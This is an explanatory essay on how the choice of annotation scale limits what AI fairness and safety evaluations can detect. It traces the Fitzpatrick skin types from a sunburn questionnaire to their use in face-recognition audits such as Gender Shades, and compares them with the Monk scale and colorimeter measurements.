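# How the choice of annotation scale limits what AI safety and fairness evaluations can detect

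## How a rating becomes an evaluation result

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do, how well it does it, or how it behaves. Some evaluations have results that can be checked directly, such as whether a sum is right or a program runs. In many others, someone has to judge how dark the skin on a face is, or how harmful a chatbot's reply is, and record that judgment by choosing from a set of options. These options, with the instructions and examples that define them, make up the annotation scale. The options might be six skin types, "safe" and "unsafe", or the whole numbers from 1 to 5.

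Researchers often say little about how they label their data. *Skin Deep* (Barrett et al., 2023) reviewed 50 computer-vision papers that labelled people by skin tone. Only nine described the labelling in detail, analysed how uncertain the labels were and reported the spread of skin tones in the data. Eight did not name the scale they used.

Skin-tone labels matter most in a disaggregated audit, a test that reports a system's error rate separately for each group of people. Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, show why anyone would bother with a small piece of arithmetic. Take 100 test cases, 90 from group A and 10 from group B. A system that gets every A right and every B wrong scores 90% overall, and the total failure on group B disappears into a respectable average. (They avoid the word "audit" themselves, since in other industries it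 means an official examination with agreed responsibilities. The looser use is common in computer vision.)

Harm ratings are part of behavioural evaluation, which scores what a model says or does. The rater is often an AI judge, a language model that evaluators instruct to score another model's outputs.

### Evaluation as measurement

Social scientists have long worked with quantities that nobody can observe directly, and *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought their vocabulary to computing. A construct is the property someone wants to measure, such as socioeconomic status, which researchers infer from income, education, occupation and the like. An operationalization is the procedure that turns the construct into numbers. Income alone is one operationalization of socioeconomic status, but it works badly for a wealthy artist who earns little. Even measuring height involves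 decisions, such as whether to count shoes and whether standing height is the relevant figure for someone who uses a wheelchair. Jacobs and Wallach argue that computer scientists tend to treat a construct and its operationalization as the same thing, and so overlook the mismatches between them that cause much of the harm.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, apply the same thinking to systems that produce text and images, using a four-level scheme from political science. The top level is the background concept, which covers everything people might mean by, say, text that demeans a social group. The second is the systematized concept, an explicit definition tied to observable features, such as passages that equate a group with animals or a disease. The third level consists of the instruments (annotation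 guidelines, classifiers, scoring rules and aggregation procedures), and the fourth consists of the measurements themselves.

The scheme is useful because it separates the question of whether the definition is right, which people with no technical training can debate, from the question of whether the instruments capture that definition. Wallach and colleagues say that machine-learning researchers tend to go straight from the background concept to the instruments. Their example is StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks (fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule) for stereotyping in language models. Neither came with a full definition of a stereotype, so the crowdworkers who helped build them had to rely on their own. Workers could reasonably disagree about whether a factually true generalization about a group counts as a stereotype, and the score mixes their answers together.

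Developers sometimes reply that they already check their instruments against labelled data. Wallach and colleagues call this a very narrow notion of validity and warn that widely used labels may never have been properly checked themselves.

### From construct to claim

Evaluators produce a published result from ratings in five steps. They choose a construct, use a scale to divide it into categories, have raters each pick a category, combine the ratings, and use the combined labels to support a claim.

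*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known skin-tone audit, tested three commercial systems that classify faces as male or female. It used skin type instead of race, the more obvious construct, because people within one racial category can look very different and because the categories themselves vary between countries and over time. There was also a physical reason to suspect that skin colour mattered, since default camera settings suit lighter skin. SimpleSafetyTests, a chatbot benchmark, consists of 100 blunt requests that touch on self-harm, violence and illegal activity. Its construct is whether a model replies safely to requests of that kind, which is much narrower than whether the model is safe.

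The next step is choosing a scale. Buolamwini and Gebru used the Fitzpatrick skin types, a dermatological classification that sorts skin into six categories by how it reacts to sun. They knew the scale was uneven. Three of the six types can apply to people whom observers perceive as White, which leaves coarse categories for much of the rest of the world. Harm has no standard scale. The AIMS entry *SimpleSafetyTests*, from a Stanford research group, describes marking replies as safe or unsafe. AIMS's *XSTest* reports that the original evaluation of a related benchmark, which checks whether models refuse harmless prompts that sound dangerous, used four ordered levels. For toxicity, *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (Jo, Kim and Hee, 2026) cites some studies that score from 0 to 1 and others that score from 1 to 5. Each point on such a scale needs an anchor, which is the wording, colour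 patch or example that shows the rater what the point means.

A person or a model then picks a category. In *Gender Shades*, three annotators, including the two authors, labelled photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and a board-certified dermatologist supplied the definitive skin type. An AI judge works from a prompt. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes the inputs as a criterion such as safety, the item or items to assess, an instruction to assess them singly or compare them, and sometimes a reference answer. The judge returns a score, label or ranking, and may add an explanation. The prompt can be short. In the simpler of Jo and colleagues' two set-ups, it asks the judge to evaluate the overall toxicity of a text, describes the scale, and instructs the judge to return a single number.

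Combining ratings can lose information. Buolamwini and Gebru merged types I to III into "lighter" (681 people) and types IV to VI into "darker" (589), and based their headline comparison on these two groups, so a type IV face and a type VI face count the same. The merger does less damage here than it would elsewhere because they had picked countries whose majority populations sit at opposite ends of the scale. Combining ratings can also change what a number measures. In a large public set of news-site comments, which Jo and colleagues use, up to ten people rated each comment as "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" or "not toxic". The toxicity score is the share of raters who chose "very toxic" or "toxic". A score of 0.6 therefore means that six in ten raters chose one of those two labels, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the comment is moderately toxic.

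The last step is to make a claim from the results. In fairness research, Buolamwini and Gebru found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and no higher than 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. In safety, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator: Stanford's HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) reported an average over five tests for one model from each of six companies, with averages from 0.84 to 0.98. Such an average doesn't show the individual replies or how the judge rated them.

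### What arithmetic a scale permits

Averages like these depend on assumptions about the numbers. The standard account of which statistics a scale permits is *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946). Stevens classified scales by how their values can be relabelled without changing what they mean. In his view, a statistic is legitimate if it still holds after any such relabelling.

| Scale | What the numbers convey | Example | What they permit |
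|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Same or different | Numbers on football shirts | Counting, most common category |
| Ordinal | Order as well | Hardness of minerals | Median and percentiles as well |
| Interval | Equal distances as well | Temperature in Celsius | Mean and standard deviation as well |
| Ratio | A true zero as well | Length | Ratios ("twice as long") as well |

Fitzpatrick types are ordinal at best when they stand for skin colour. A harm rating from 1 to 5 is also ordinal at best, because the step from 1 to 2 may not equal the step from 4 to 5. Suppose one chatbot gets harm ratings of 3, 3 and 3, and another gets 1, 1 and 5. The first looks worse because its mean is 3, against about 2.3 for the second. If the top category is numbered 10 instead of 5, the order of the categories is unchanged, but the second chatbot's mean rises to 4 and it looks worse. The medians are 3 and 1 in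 both cases. Whether one terrible reply outweighs three mediocre ones is a question about harm, but when means are compared, the answer depends on the numbers the designer assigned to the categories.

This problem doesn't arise with two-category scales. If "safe" is 1 and "unsafe" is 0, the mean is just the proportion of safe replies. But the SimpleSafetyTests scores in AIMS include intermediate judge ratings between 0 and 1. Averaging them counts a reply rated 0.5 as exactly half a safe reply, a choice that should be justified.

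Researchers disagree about how strictly to apply Stevens's scale categories. Stevens himself conceded that "illegal" averages often lead to fruitful results, with errors that grow as the true intervals become more unequal. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object that people who use his categories as rules ignore both the old criticisms and decades of work in data analysis. The current debate is mostly about scores that average many questionnaire items. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026), a paper on human-computer interaction research, reports broad agreement that answers to a single ordinal item should not be treated as metric numbers. A judge's 1-to-5 harm score seems to be such an item. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) point out in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* that leaderboards still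 routinely treat such scores as interval data.

### Fine-grained, consistent and wrong

A scale that passes Stevens's test can still measure poorly. Granularity is how many distinct levels a scale offers and where the boundaries between them fall. Reliability is how consistently repeated ratings of the same items give the same result. Construct validity is how well the scores reflect the intended construct and support the way people use them, and a scale can lack it even when its granularity and reliability are good.

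Jacobs and Wallach's clearest example comes from American healthcare, where software selects patients for programmes that offer extra help with complex conditions. The construct is how much care a patient needs, which many of these systems operationalize as how much the patient's care costs. Cost in dollars is fine-grained and repeatable, and it is a ratio scale, so sums, averages and ratios are all meaningful. But a patient with poor access to care runs up smaller bills than an equally sick patient with good access. Black and white patients with comparable needs had very different costs, and in one system that Obermeyer and colleagues analysed, only 18% of the patients selected were Black.

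More data would not have helped, because averaging cancels random error, the kind that makes a measurement unreliable, but not systematic error. If you measure someone's height many times with an accurate ruler, the mean approaches their true height. But men on dating sites overstate their height more often than women do, and by more, and averaging a million profiles would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong figure. Katoch and colleagues make the same point about AI judges, which may favour longer answers or models from their own maker. Extra comparisons then narrow the confidence interval around a biased estimate.

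Construct validity is a matter of degree, and it depends on how an instrument is used as well as on the instrument itself. Wallach and colleagues insist that evaluators check it again whenever they use an instrument in a new context. One way to check is to see whether tests of the same construct agree. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks for the same broad concept often rank the models quite differently. Some of those tests may be bad, or they may reflect different but defensible ideas of the concept; the correlations alone don't show which. Rankings on BBQ-accuracy, a test of social bias, correlate more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks. BBQ-accuracy is also one of the five tests in the Future of Life Institute's safety average.

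### When the answer is "no difference"

This matters most for null results. Six years before *Gender Shades*, Farinella and Dugelay (2012), in *Demographic Classification*, asked whether ethnicity affects automatic gender classification. They compared classifiers trained on one ethnic group with classifiers trained on a mixture. On Caucasian faces, the best single-group classifier reached 93.8% accuracy, and its mixed counterparts averaged 94.8%. They concluded that, for the features they had selected, gender and ethnicity do not affect each other.

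Their ethnicity scale had two categories, Caucasian and non-Caucasian. They sensibly left out a separate Asian category because it would have held too few faces. But this put the other 299 people in a single group, so the study could not detect a problem specific to the darkest-skinned among them. The researchers had also converted every image to grey and equalised its contrast, which removes some of the variation in skin tone. Their study and *Gender Shades* used different classifiers and asked somewhat different questions, so the scale alone can't explain their different results.

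Safety scores may also hide differences between models. On SimpleSafetyTests, the six companies' models scored between 0.92 and 1.00, and AIMS lists the benchmark as saturated, meaning that models score so close to the top that it barely separates them. The same six scored between 0.40 and 0.98 on HarmBench, another safety test in the same table. The two tests differ in their prompts as well as their scoring, but anyone who had seen only the SimpleSafetyTests scores would have thought the models much alike. Before taking comfort in an evaluation that reports no difference or no harm, a reader needs to know whether its scale could have shown one, which the score alone cannot settle.

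## How a sunburn questionnaire came to be used in AI audits

The Fitzpatrick skin types became the usual scale for skin-tone audits, yet the Harvard dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick did not design them to record skin colour. Anthropologists had earlier recorded it with Felix von Luschan's set of 36 opaque glass tiles. An investigator compared the tiles with skin that got little sun, such as the underside of the arm, and noted the closest match. Through the first half of the twentieth century, researchers used the results to sort populations into races. The scale was granular but not very reliable, since different investigators often matched the same person to different tiles. By the early 1950s, most had switched to instruments that measure the light skin reflects.

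### Dosing ultraviolet light

Fitzpatrick's scale came out of a treatment for psoriasis, a skin disease. Patients took methoxsalen, which makes skin more sensitive to light, and doctors then exposed them to ultraviolet A. Too high a dose burned them. According to *Are the Fitzpatrick Skin Phototypes Valid for Cancer Risk Assessment* (Sommers, Fargo and colleagues, 2019), doctors at first judged how much fair-skinned patients could tolerate by their hair and eye colour, and some patients had toxic reactions. Two people with the same colouring could react differently to the same light.

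In 1975 Fitzpatrick asked patients how their skin responded to 45 to 60 minutes of midday sun in a Boston summer, and in particular whether they had a burn 24 hours later and a tan after a week. He used their answers to sort them into four types. People of type I burned and peeled easily, and the burn lasted several days. People of type IV had no burn the next day and a good tan by the seventh day. Types II and III were in between. Each type also had a typical look (pale skin, blue eyes and fair hair for type I), but the answers about burning and tanning provided the new information.

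Skin types worked tolerably well for choosing doses. Sommers and colleagues cite multi-centre psoriasis studies in which only 2% to 3% of participants failed to improve or had to stop treatment. The evidence that skin types track sunburn itself is weaker. In one study of 22 people, skin type rose with the dose of ultraviolet that reddened the skin, but another study, of 790 White students, found no significant correlation.

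The original four types covered only people whom Fitzpatrick classed as white. About a decade later he added type V for brown skin and type VI for black skin. Sommers and colleagues date the addition to 1986, when Fitzpatrick also published a book chapter on how ultraviolet light changes pigment. Other accounts give 1988, the year of his article *The validity and practicality of sun-reactive skin types I through VI*. Computer scientists usually cite the article, which probably explains the later date.

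Adding types V and VI changed what the scale measured, because each covered everyone of a given colour, while types I to IV separated people of broadly similar colour by how they burned. By the time Sommers and colleagues interviewed women in Philadelphia and San Juan, between 2008 and 2014, the standard descriptions combined colour and burning. Type III was "fair, sometimes burns" and type VI was "dark brown or black, never burns", so a woman with dark brown skin who burned had no correct answer to choose.

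Such people are common. In a survey of 2,085 randomly selected Black Californians, 59% said that none of the type descriptions fitted them. In a South African survey, 95.6% of the 390 Black participants described their skin as sensitive to the sun. The word "tan" was also a problem, because some Black participants in another study said that they didn't tan, their skin just got darker. Susan Taylor, the dermatologist who founded the Skin of Color Society, told the Reuters reporter Paresh Dave in 2021 that many people would take her for a type V, which supposedly burns rarely or never, but she does burn.

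### Six colours that were not Fitzpatrick's

Technology companies adopted the scale for its colours. In 2014 Unicode, the industry body that standardises emoji, based its five skin tones on the Fitzpatrick types, merging the two lightest. According to Dave, Unicode recommended the scale as "without negative associations".

Face recognition had its own six-point skin tone scale. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored the Janus benchmarks, a series of public face collections for testing recognition software. Without asking about sunburn, people sorted the faces in the images into light pink, light yellow, medium pink/brown, medium yellow/brown, medium dark brown and dark brown.

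The Fitzpatrick and Janus scales have six steps each, and researchers began to treat them as one. In *Revisiting the Fitzpatrick Scale and Face Photo-based Estimates of Skin Phenotypes*, Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2020) found this confusion in a face-recognition study published the same year by Krishnapriya and colleagues. That study justified its use of Fitzpatrick ratings partly by precedent, citing four examples. Two of the four, the Janus labels and a study by Lu and colleagues that relied on those labels, had used the six Janus colours, so the Fitzpatrick scale appeared more popular than it was.

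Howard and colleagues, funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, also noted that Fitzpatrick wrote his questionnaire because doctors who relied on appearance made medical errors, yet computer-vision researchers were now assigning his types by appearance.

### *Gender Shades*

The study that made the scale standard first examined existing face collections. One of its two authors assigned a Fitzpatrick type to each of the 500 public figures in IJB-A, the first Janus benchmark, based on a single photograph of each person. They did the same for 2,194 people in Adience, a benchmark for guessing gender and age. People with types I to III made up 79.6% of IJB-A and 86.2% of Adience. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of IJB-A.

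Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built the set of parliamentarians, choosing countries with many women in parliament as well as contrasting skin colours. Politicians were convenient subjects because their identities are public and government websites post their portraits under permissive licences. The portraits were also easy material, with steady lighting and people facing the camera. In April and May 2017 the two researchers ran them through commercial systems from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Overall accuracy was between 87.9% and 93.7%. The errors fell very unevenly:

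| System | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Darker-skinned women made up about a fifth of the set but well over half of each system's errors. Face++ was most accurate on darker-skinned men, which a comparison by skin type alone would not have shown.

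"Darker" here means types IV to VI, and "lighter" means types I to III. Buolamwini and Gebru merged the types into two groups as a precaution, because they had no instrument readings and had not given the politicians the questionnaire, so a label could easily be one type off. With two groups, mislabeling a type V person as VI doesn't change their group, although mislabeling a type III person as IV still does. They reported results for the six separate types in the supplementary material.

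Photo quality could also have explained the errors, because the European portraits tended to have higher resolution and less variation in pose than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this using South Africa alone, which had 437 members with a wide range of skin types and consistently good portraits. They found the same pattern there, with Microsoft's system misclassifying 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and no one else.

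That check addresses the photographs, but it doesn't show that skin colour itself confused the systems. The authors acknowledged that darker skin might go along with face shapes, or ways of presenting as a man or a woman, that were scarce in the training data. Later in 2018, Muthukumar and colleagues altered the lightness of faces directly and found that gender-classification accuracy didn't change. The disparity remains, but their result makes lightness a less likely cause of it.

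Howard and colleagues' survey of later studies of other systems shows mixed results. Wilson and colleagues (2019) found that pedestrian-detection software was worse at detecting people with Fitzpatrick types IV to VI. Cook and colleagues (2019) tested eleven commercial face-recognition systems. Instead of using Fitzpatrick types, they used a separate photograph of each person to estimate how much light the person's skin reflected. On some cameras, people with less reflective skin got lower similarity scores. Krishnapriya and colleagues found that systems more often mistook two different people for the same person when those people were classified as Black or African American, but these errors were not associated with Fitzpatrick ratings. Skin tone may have little to do with that kind of error, or the ratings, which were made by looking at photographs, may have been too poor to show a link.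 It is hard to tell which from those ratings alone.

### The scale becomes infrastructure

Scientists who ran similar studies after *Gender Shades* popularised the scale told Dave that they used it to stay consistent with earlier work, a reason unrelated to the scale's quality. Model cards, the short documents that developers publish alongside a model to report how it performs under different conditions, also helped keep the scale in use. Mitchell and colleagues, who proposed model cards in 2018, listed Fitzpatrick skin types among the conditions to report.

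Large labelled datasets came next, including Fitzpatrick 17k, which Groh, Harris and colleagues released in 2021 in *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks Trained on Clinical Images in Dermatology*. It contains 16,577 photographs of skin conditions from two online atlases. Two to five annotators from the labelling company Scale AI assigned each photograph a Fitzpatrick skin type, with more annotators when agreement was poor or their past accuracy was low. A board-certified dermatologist had typed 312 images as a reference. On these, annotators chose the dermatologist's exact type 59% of the time for type VI but only 25% of the time for type III, and came within one type 71% to 85% of the time, depending on the type. The dermatologist also worked from photographs, so even perfect agreement would not have shown how a patient's skin reacts to sun.

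These rough labels were still good enough to reveal a large imbalance in the collection, which had 7,755 images of types I and II and 2,168 of types V and VI. It had no type VI images for 25 of its 114 skin conditions. When Groh and colleagues trained a model on types I and II alone, it correctly identified the condition in 15.9% of type III images and 9.0% of type VI images. But they found no systematic pattern in accuracy across skin types when they trained on a random mixture of all types. They acknowledged that the scale doesn't capture the full diversity of skin.

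Facebook's researchers had similar doubts about the scale but still used it for Casual Conversations, a dataset of videos of 3,000 people that the company released in 2021 for testing AI systems. According to Dave, they wrote that the scale clearly fails to cover the diversity within brown and black skin. Eight raters assigned the types. The face-recognition company AnyVision gave its raters celebrities as anchors: the baseball player Derek Jeter for type IV, the model Tyra Banks for type V and the rapper 50 Cent for type VI. A rater following those anchors compares each person with a memory of a celebrity, and that memory depends on the lighting the rater remembers the celebrity in.

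By this point very little of the original procedure was left.

| | Fitzpatrick's clinic, 1975 | A typical AI audit after 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Reaction to sun | Visible skin colour |
| Who judges | The patient | A stranger |
| What they judge | Their own body, from experience | A photograph or video |
| Categories | Four (six from the 1980s) | Six, often merged into two |
| Use | Choosing an ultraviolet dose | Comparing error rates |

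No one person made all these changes, and most were sensible responses to practical limits. An auditor working from photographs, for example, can't ask the people in them how easily they burn. But the scale kept its name and, with it, its reputation in dermatology. Buolamwini and Gebru chose it partly for its scientific origins, and noted that dermatologists treat it as the gold standard for classifying skin. That reputation was based on the questionnaire, and even there it was questionable. Howard and colleagues concluded that the ratings in computer vision probably don't reflect Fitzpatrick skin type at all, and that Fitzpatrick type was never an appropriate measure of skin colour.

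### The case for a rough first measure

Buolamwini and Gebru called the scale a starting point for auditing. Deborah Raji, then a fellow at Mozilla working on AI audits, defended it to Dave similarly, as a first measure that could raise red flags in a fairly immature market. That was a good argument in 2017, because waiting for a better scale would have left the classifiers' failures undiscovered. None of the three companies had reported how its gender classifier scored on existing benchmarks, let alone by skin colour, and the gaps turned out to be wide enough for a crude scale to detect.

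The argument is much weaker when an audit finds no disparity. In 2021 Google announced that some Android phones could measure a person's pulse through the camera, with an average error of 1.8% whether the user had light or dark skin. Its testers had used the six Fitzpatrick types. Like Farinella and Dugelay's single non-Caucasian group, those broad categories could have hidden a failure on the darkest skin. Clinicians at the University of California San Diego had already warned in a medical journal that the scale might be giving "false assurances" about smartwatch heart-rate readings on darker skin.

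More recently, Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes (2025) defended the Fitzpatrick scale in *Fairness is in the details*. They prefer it for auditing face datasets because it is thoroughly defined in dermatology and already widely used. They argue that the Monk Skin Tone scale, a newer chart of ten colours, has so many shades that it is hard to separate groups and therefore to identify bias. This objection has some merit, because every extra category leaves fewer faces in each group and makes neighbouring groups harder to tell apart.

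Lafargue and colleagues' own labelling shows the problem with the first half of the argument. Three people without expert training assigned the types by eye and could hardly distinguish type III from type IV, so the team merged the two. The definition separates these types by how they burn, which a photograph doesn't show. In addition, 10,000 of the images came from a face-generating program. The people in them don't exist, so they have no skin type under the dermatological definition, which depends on how skin reacts to the sun. The labels may still be usable for grouping images by appearance, but the precision of the dermatological definition doesn't carry over to them.

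Dermatologists have had the same argument. *Limitations of Fitzpatrick Skin Type as a Proxy for Skin Color* (2026), published in the dermatology journal *Cutis*, recommends keeping the scale for estimating responses to ultraviolet light and adding other descriptions where colour matters. The paper attributes the scale's continued use as a stand-in for colour and race to its ease of use and the lack of a standard alternative.

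### Why Monk chose ten shades

Ellis Monk, a Harvard sociologist who studies colorism (unequal treatment according to how light or dark someone's skin is), devised his alternative to Fitzpatrick's skin types in 2019, according to the Harvard Department of Sociology's *Ellis Monk's research highlighted in The Harvard Gazette* (2026). His reasons were personal as well as academic. Reuters' *Google unveils new 10-shade skin tone scale to test AI for bias* reported in May 2022, when Google released the scale, that cameras had failed to detect his face, which he found dehumanising. Monk thought Fitzpatrick's types distinguished lighter skins well, but most of the world's people are darker, and he wanted a scale that served them better.

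Monk's scale is a row of colours from which the rater picks the closest, much as von Luschan's users did with their tiles. It does not ask how skin reacts to the sun. An early version had coloured spheres and a wider range of tones. Monk cut it to ten tones because, as he told the Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences, ten is "pretty much the breaking point" at which people can still use a subjective scale consistently. Google's *A closer look at the research* likewise says that annotators would find it almost impossible to rate images reliably on a 40-point scale.

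The number ten comes from a judgment about raters, and other people judge differently. Victor Casale, a cosmetics maker who had developed 40 shades of foundation and helped Crayola with its skin-tone crayons, told Dave that technology standards should have 12 to 18 tones, given how accurately screens show colour. Monk also picked the colours by judgment, using Photoshop and other digital art tools. Google says the simplest method would have been to space colour values evenly from light to dark brown, but that this would have ignored how different communities have experienced colorism. Others could have checked the rule behind an evenly spaced scale, but Monk's depends on his eye until somebody compares it with measured skin.

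The main evidence for Monk's scale is a survey published in *Which Skin Tone Measures are the Most Inclusive?* (2024) by Courtney Heldreth, a social psychologist at Google, with Monk, Eyee and others. They asked 2,214 people in the United States about three scales: Fitzpatrick's six types, Monk's ten shades and the 40-shade palette of Fenty Beauty, the singer Rihanna's cosmetics brand. Respondents, especially women, people of colour and those with darker skin, found the Fitzpatrick scale less inclusive than the other two. The survey found no statistically significant difference between Monk's ten shades and Fenty's 40 in how well people felt represented.

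The survey is decent evidence that people can find themselves on the scale, which did about as well as Fenty's range with a quarter of the shades. Monk has said that giving people "something they can see themselves in" was part of the point. But the survey came from the scale's designer and the company that had adopted it, and every respondent lived in one country. Respondents also judged their own skin, whereas an auditor needs to know whether a stranger looking at a photograph will pick the same shade as the person in it would, and whether ten groups are enough to show where a camera starts to fail. Google's head of product for responsible AI, Tulsee Doshi, warned at the launch that differences in lighting and raters' personal perceptions could still bias the labels.

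## What skin-tone ratings measure when checked against an instrument

The survey of Monk's scale measured whether people felt represented, and Fitzpatrick never defined his types by measured colour. Researchers can still check either scale against an instrument, because skin colour can be physically measured, unlike the harm in a chatbot's reply. Several teams have done this and found that a skin-tone rating depends partly on the skin, but also on the background behind the chart, the camera and the race of the person in the picture.

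### How a colorimeter reads skin

A colorimeter is a handheld device that an operator presses against the skin. Two of the main studies used a model that lights a patch of 7 square millimetres with two white LEDs and records the red, green and blue light reflected back. Because the device supplies its own light, room lighting affects its readings far less than it affects a photograph. The operators recalibrated it twice a day against a white plate.

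In *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias*, Cook, Howard and colleagues (2024) measured the skin colour of more than 1,700 American volunteers and converted each reading to CIELAB, a colour system in which equal numerical steps are meant to look roughly equal to people. L* is lightness, from 0 (black) to 100 (white), a* runs from green to red, and b* runs from blue to yellow. Hue is the angle arctan(b*/a*), in degrees, and is lower for pinker skin and higher for yellower skin. For example, if a* and b* are both 16, the hue is 45°, and if a* drops to 10, the hue rises to 58°. The volunteers' lightness ranged from about 30 to 70 and their hue from about 20° to 65°.

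Medical researchers often condense the reading into one figure, the Individual Typology Angle (ITA):

ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180/π

A higher angle means lighter skin. The formula leaves out a*, so it ignores how red the skin is. At an L* of 60, the two example colours above have the same ITA, 32°, although one is noticeably pinker.

Cook and colleagues also object that the fixed reference point of 50 has no theoretical support. Because of it, yellower skin can score as darker or lighter even when its lightness hasn't changed. If b*, which measures yellowness, rises from 16 to 20, the angle falls from 32° to 27° at an L* of 60, as if the skin had darkened, but rises from −32° to −27° at an L* of 40, as if it had lightened.

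Researchers commonly divide the angle into six classes, from "very light" to "dark". *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling* (Weir, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that the system's developers worked from more than 35,000 measurements, all of people of European ancestry. The classes are correspondingly coarse at the dark end. Of the ten evenly spaced colours on Cook and colleagues' chart, the darkest four all count as "dark".

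Thong, Joniak and Xiang (2023), in *Beyond Skin Tone*, measured lightness and hue in common image datasets and found that light, reddish skin was overrepresented and dark, yellowish skin was underrepresented. An audit that recorded only lightness would have missed the imbalance in hue.

### Fitzpatrick types against the colorimeter

In *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics*, Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2021) asked people about their own skin, which is a fairer test of the Fitzpatrick scale than rating photographs. The 345 participants, 181 of whom described themselves as Black or African American and 164 as White, came to a US government-affiliated biometrics laboratory in Maryland in May 2019. Each chose one of six descriptions, from "Highly sensitive, always burns, never tans" to "Sun insensitive, never burns, deeply pigmented". An operator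 took a colorimeter reading near each cheekbone, and the researchers averaged the two.

Self-reported race predicted participants' measured skin lightness (L*) better than Fitzpatrick type, which classifies skin by how it reacts to sun. Fitzpatrick type accounted for 48% of the variation in L* (R² = 0.48). Race, recorded in only two categories, accounted for 72%, and the two together accounted for 77%.

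Even the 0.48 overstates how well the types track skin lightness. Black participants chose type VI most often and White participants chose type III, so much of the association between type and lightness reflected race. Howard and colleagues separated the two with Kendall's tau, a correlation based on comparing people in pairs. It is 1 if the person with the higher type is always the darker of the pair, and about 0 if type doesn't help predict who is darker. Tau was 0.51 across the whole sample but only 0.23 within each race group.

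The sample had only Black and White participants. Their measured lightness formed two separate peaks, which is ideal for a label with two categories. A single cutoff at an L* of 52 would have sorted them by race with about 10% error. Asian and Hispanic participants would probably have filled some of the gap between the peaks, and race would then have predicted lightness less well. The race figure of 0.72 is therefore a poor argument for going back to race as a stand-in for skin tone. The figure of 0.23 doesn't depend on the gap and is the stronger evidence against the Fitzpatrick scale.

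### Lightness from photographs

An auditor who has only photographs can't measure skin with a colorimeter. One alternative is to use software to calculate L* from the pixels of the face. Howard and colleagues could test this because their laboratory had about 18 photographs of each participant, some taken by nine devices on the day of the test and the others over the previous one to five years. All were taken under standard office lighting.

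The lightest and darkest photographs of the same person differed by an average of 38 L* units among Black participants and 39 among White participants, while the average difference between the two groups was 13 units. The extremes of 18 pictures differ more than two typical pictures do, but lightness in the photographs also correlated only weakly with the colorimeter readings, at 0.45. These photographs all came from one building, and pictures from the web also differ in lighting.

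The correlation rose to 0.78 when the researchers used only photographs from the test day and adjusted for each camera's average lightness. It reached 0.92 when they used one camera and a neutral grey background, and subtracted the background's lightness from the face's. Adjusting for the camera reduced the spread more than any other single step. A photograph can therefore replace a colorimeter, but usually only if the photographer planned for it. Few of the images that auditors collect meet that condition. In a simulation by Howard and colleagues, noise like that in the loosely controlled photographs caused statistical models to misattribute an effect of lightness to race.

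Photographs may record hue more reliably than lightness (L*). When Thong and colleagues used a neural network to vary the lighting on a face, L* changed by up to 6 points, while the hue angle stayed stable. But this test doesn't cover differences in how cameras render colour.

### Three scales on the same skin

Cook and colleagues, who work in the same research programme as Howard, compared the Fitzpatrick and Monk scales with their own Colorimetric Skin Tone (CST) scale, which they built from 2,517 earlier readings of people's faces. They took ten evenly spaced values of L* from 20 to 70 and estimated the typical hue and strength of colour for skin at each value. Anyone with the same readings could rebuild the chart. Monk's slides, *Skin Tone and Medical Devices*, list fieldwork in the United States and Brazil, face-generating software and maps of ultraviolet exposure among the sources of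 his colours, but Cook and colleagues note that how he chose the ten is not public.

In their first study, 1,747 volunteers rated their own skin on all three scales, and operators measured it. With race, hue and other factors held constant, L* had to change by 14.7 units for the average answer to move one step on the Fitzpatrick scale, compared with 7.4 on Monk's and 4.9 on the CST scale.

Fitzpatrick ratings changed by one type for every 14.7 units of lightness, so the 40-unit range from the lightest to the darkest volunteer changed the rating by less than three types. A scale with six categories will have larger steps than one with ten, but that doesn't fully explain steps this large, because five steps spread evenly over the same range would each cover 8 units. None of the scales conveyed much about hue. Even on Monk's, the most sensitive to it, one step took a change of 32°, and all the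 volunteers fell within a span of about 45°.

The researchers also measured how closely the colours people chose matched their skin, using straight-line distance in CIELAB. The left and right sides of one person's face differed by 3.5 units on average, so no rater could reasonably get closer than that. Most choices were much further off. On a white background, eight of the ten CST colours were within 15 units of the average skin colour of the people who chose them. Only three Monk colours (6, 7 and 9) were that close on both the white and grey backgrounds, and the five lightest Monk colours matched less well than their CST counterparts.

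This may be because Monk's five lightest colours are lighter than any volunteer's skin. When the colour codes in his slides are converted to CIELAB, those five have an L* (lightness) of about 78 or more, while the lightest volunteers reached only about 70. Black volunteers, who mostly used the darker half of the scale, were more accurate on it than other volunteers.

This part of the comparison favours the CST scale by design, because the laboratory derived the scale's colours from colorimeter readings and then scored the charts against more colorimeter readings. A bright photograph can also make a face look much lighter than a contact reading would suggest, so Monk's light colours may work better for annotating images than for rating bare skin. The difference in sensitivity is harder to explain in these ways, because it depends on how people spread their answers across the scale, not on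 whether the colours match.

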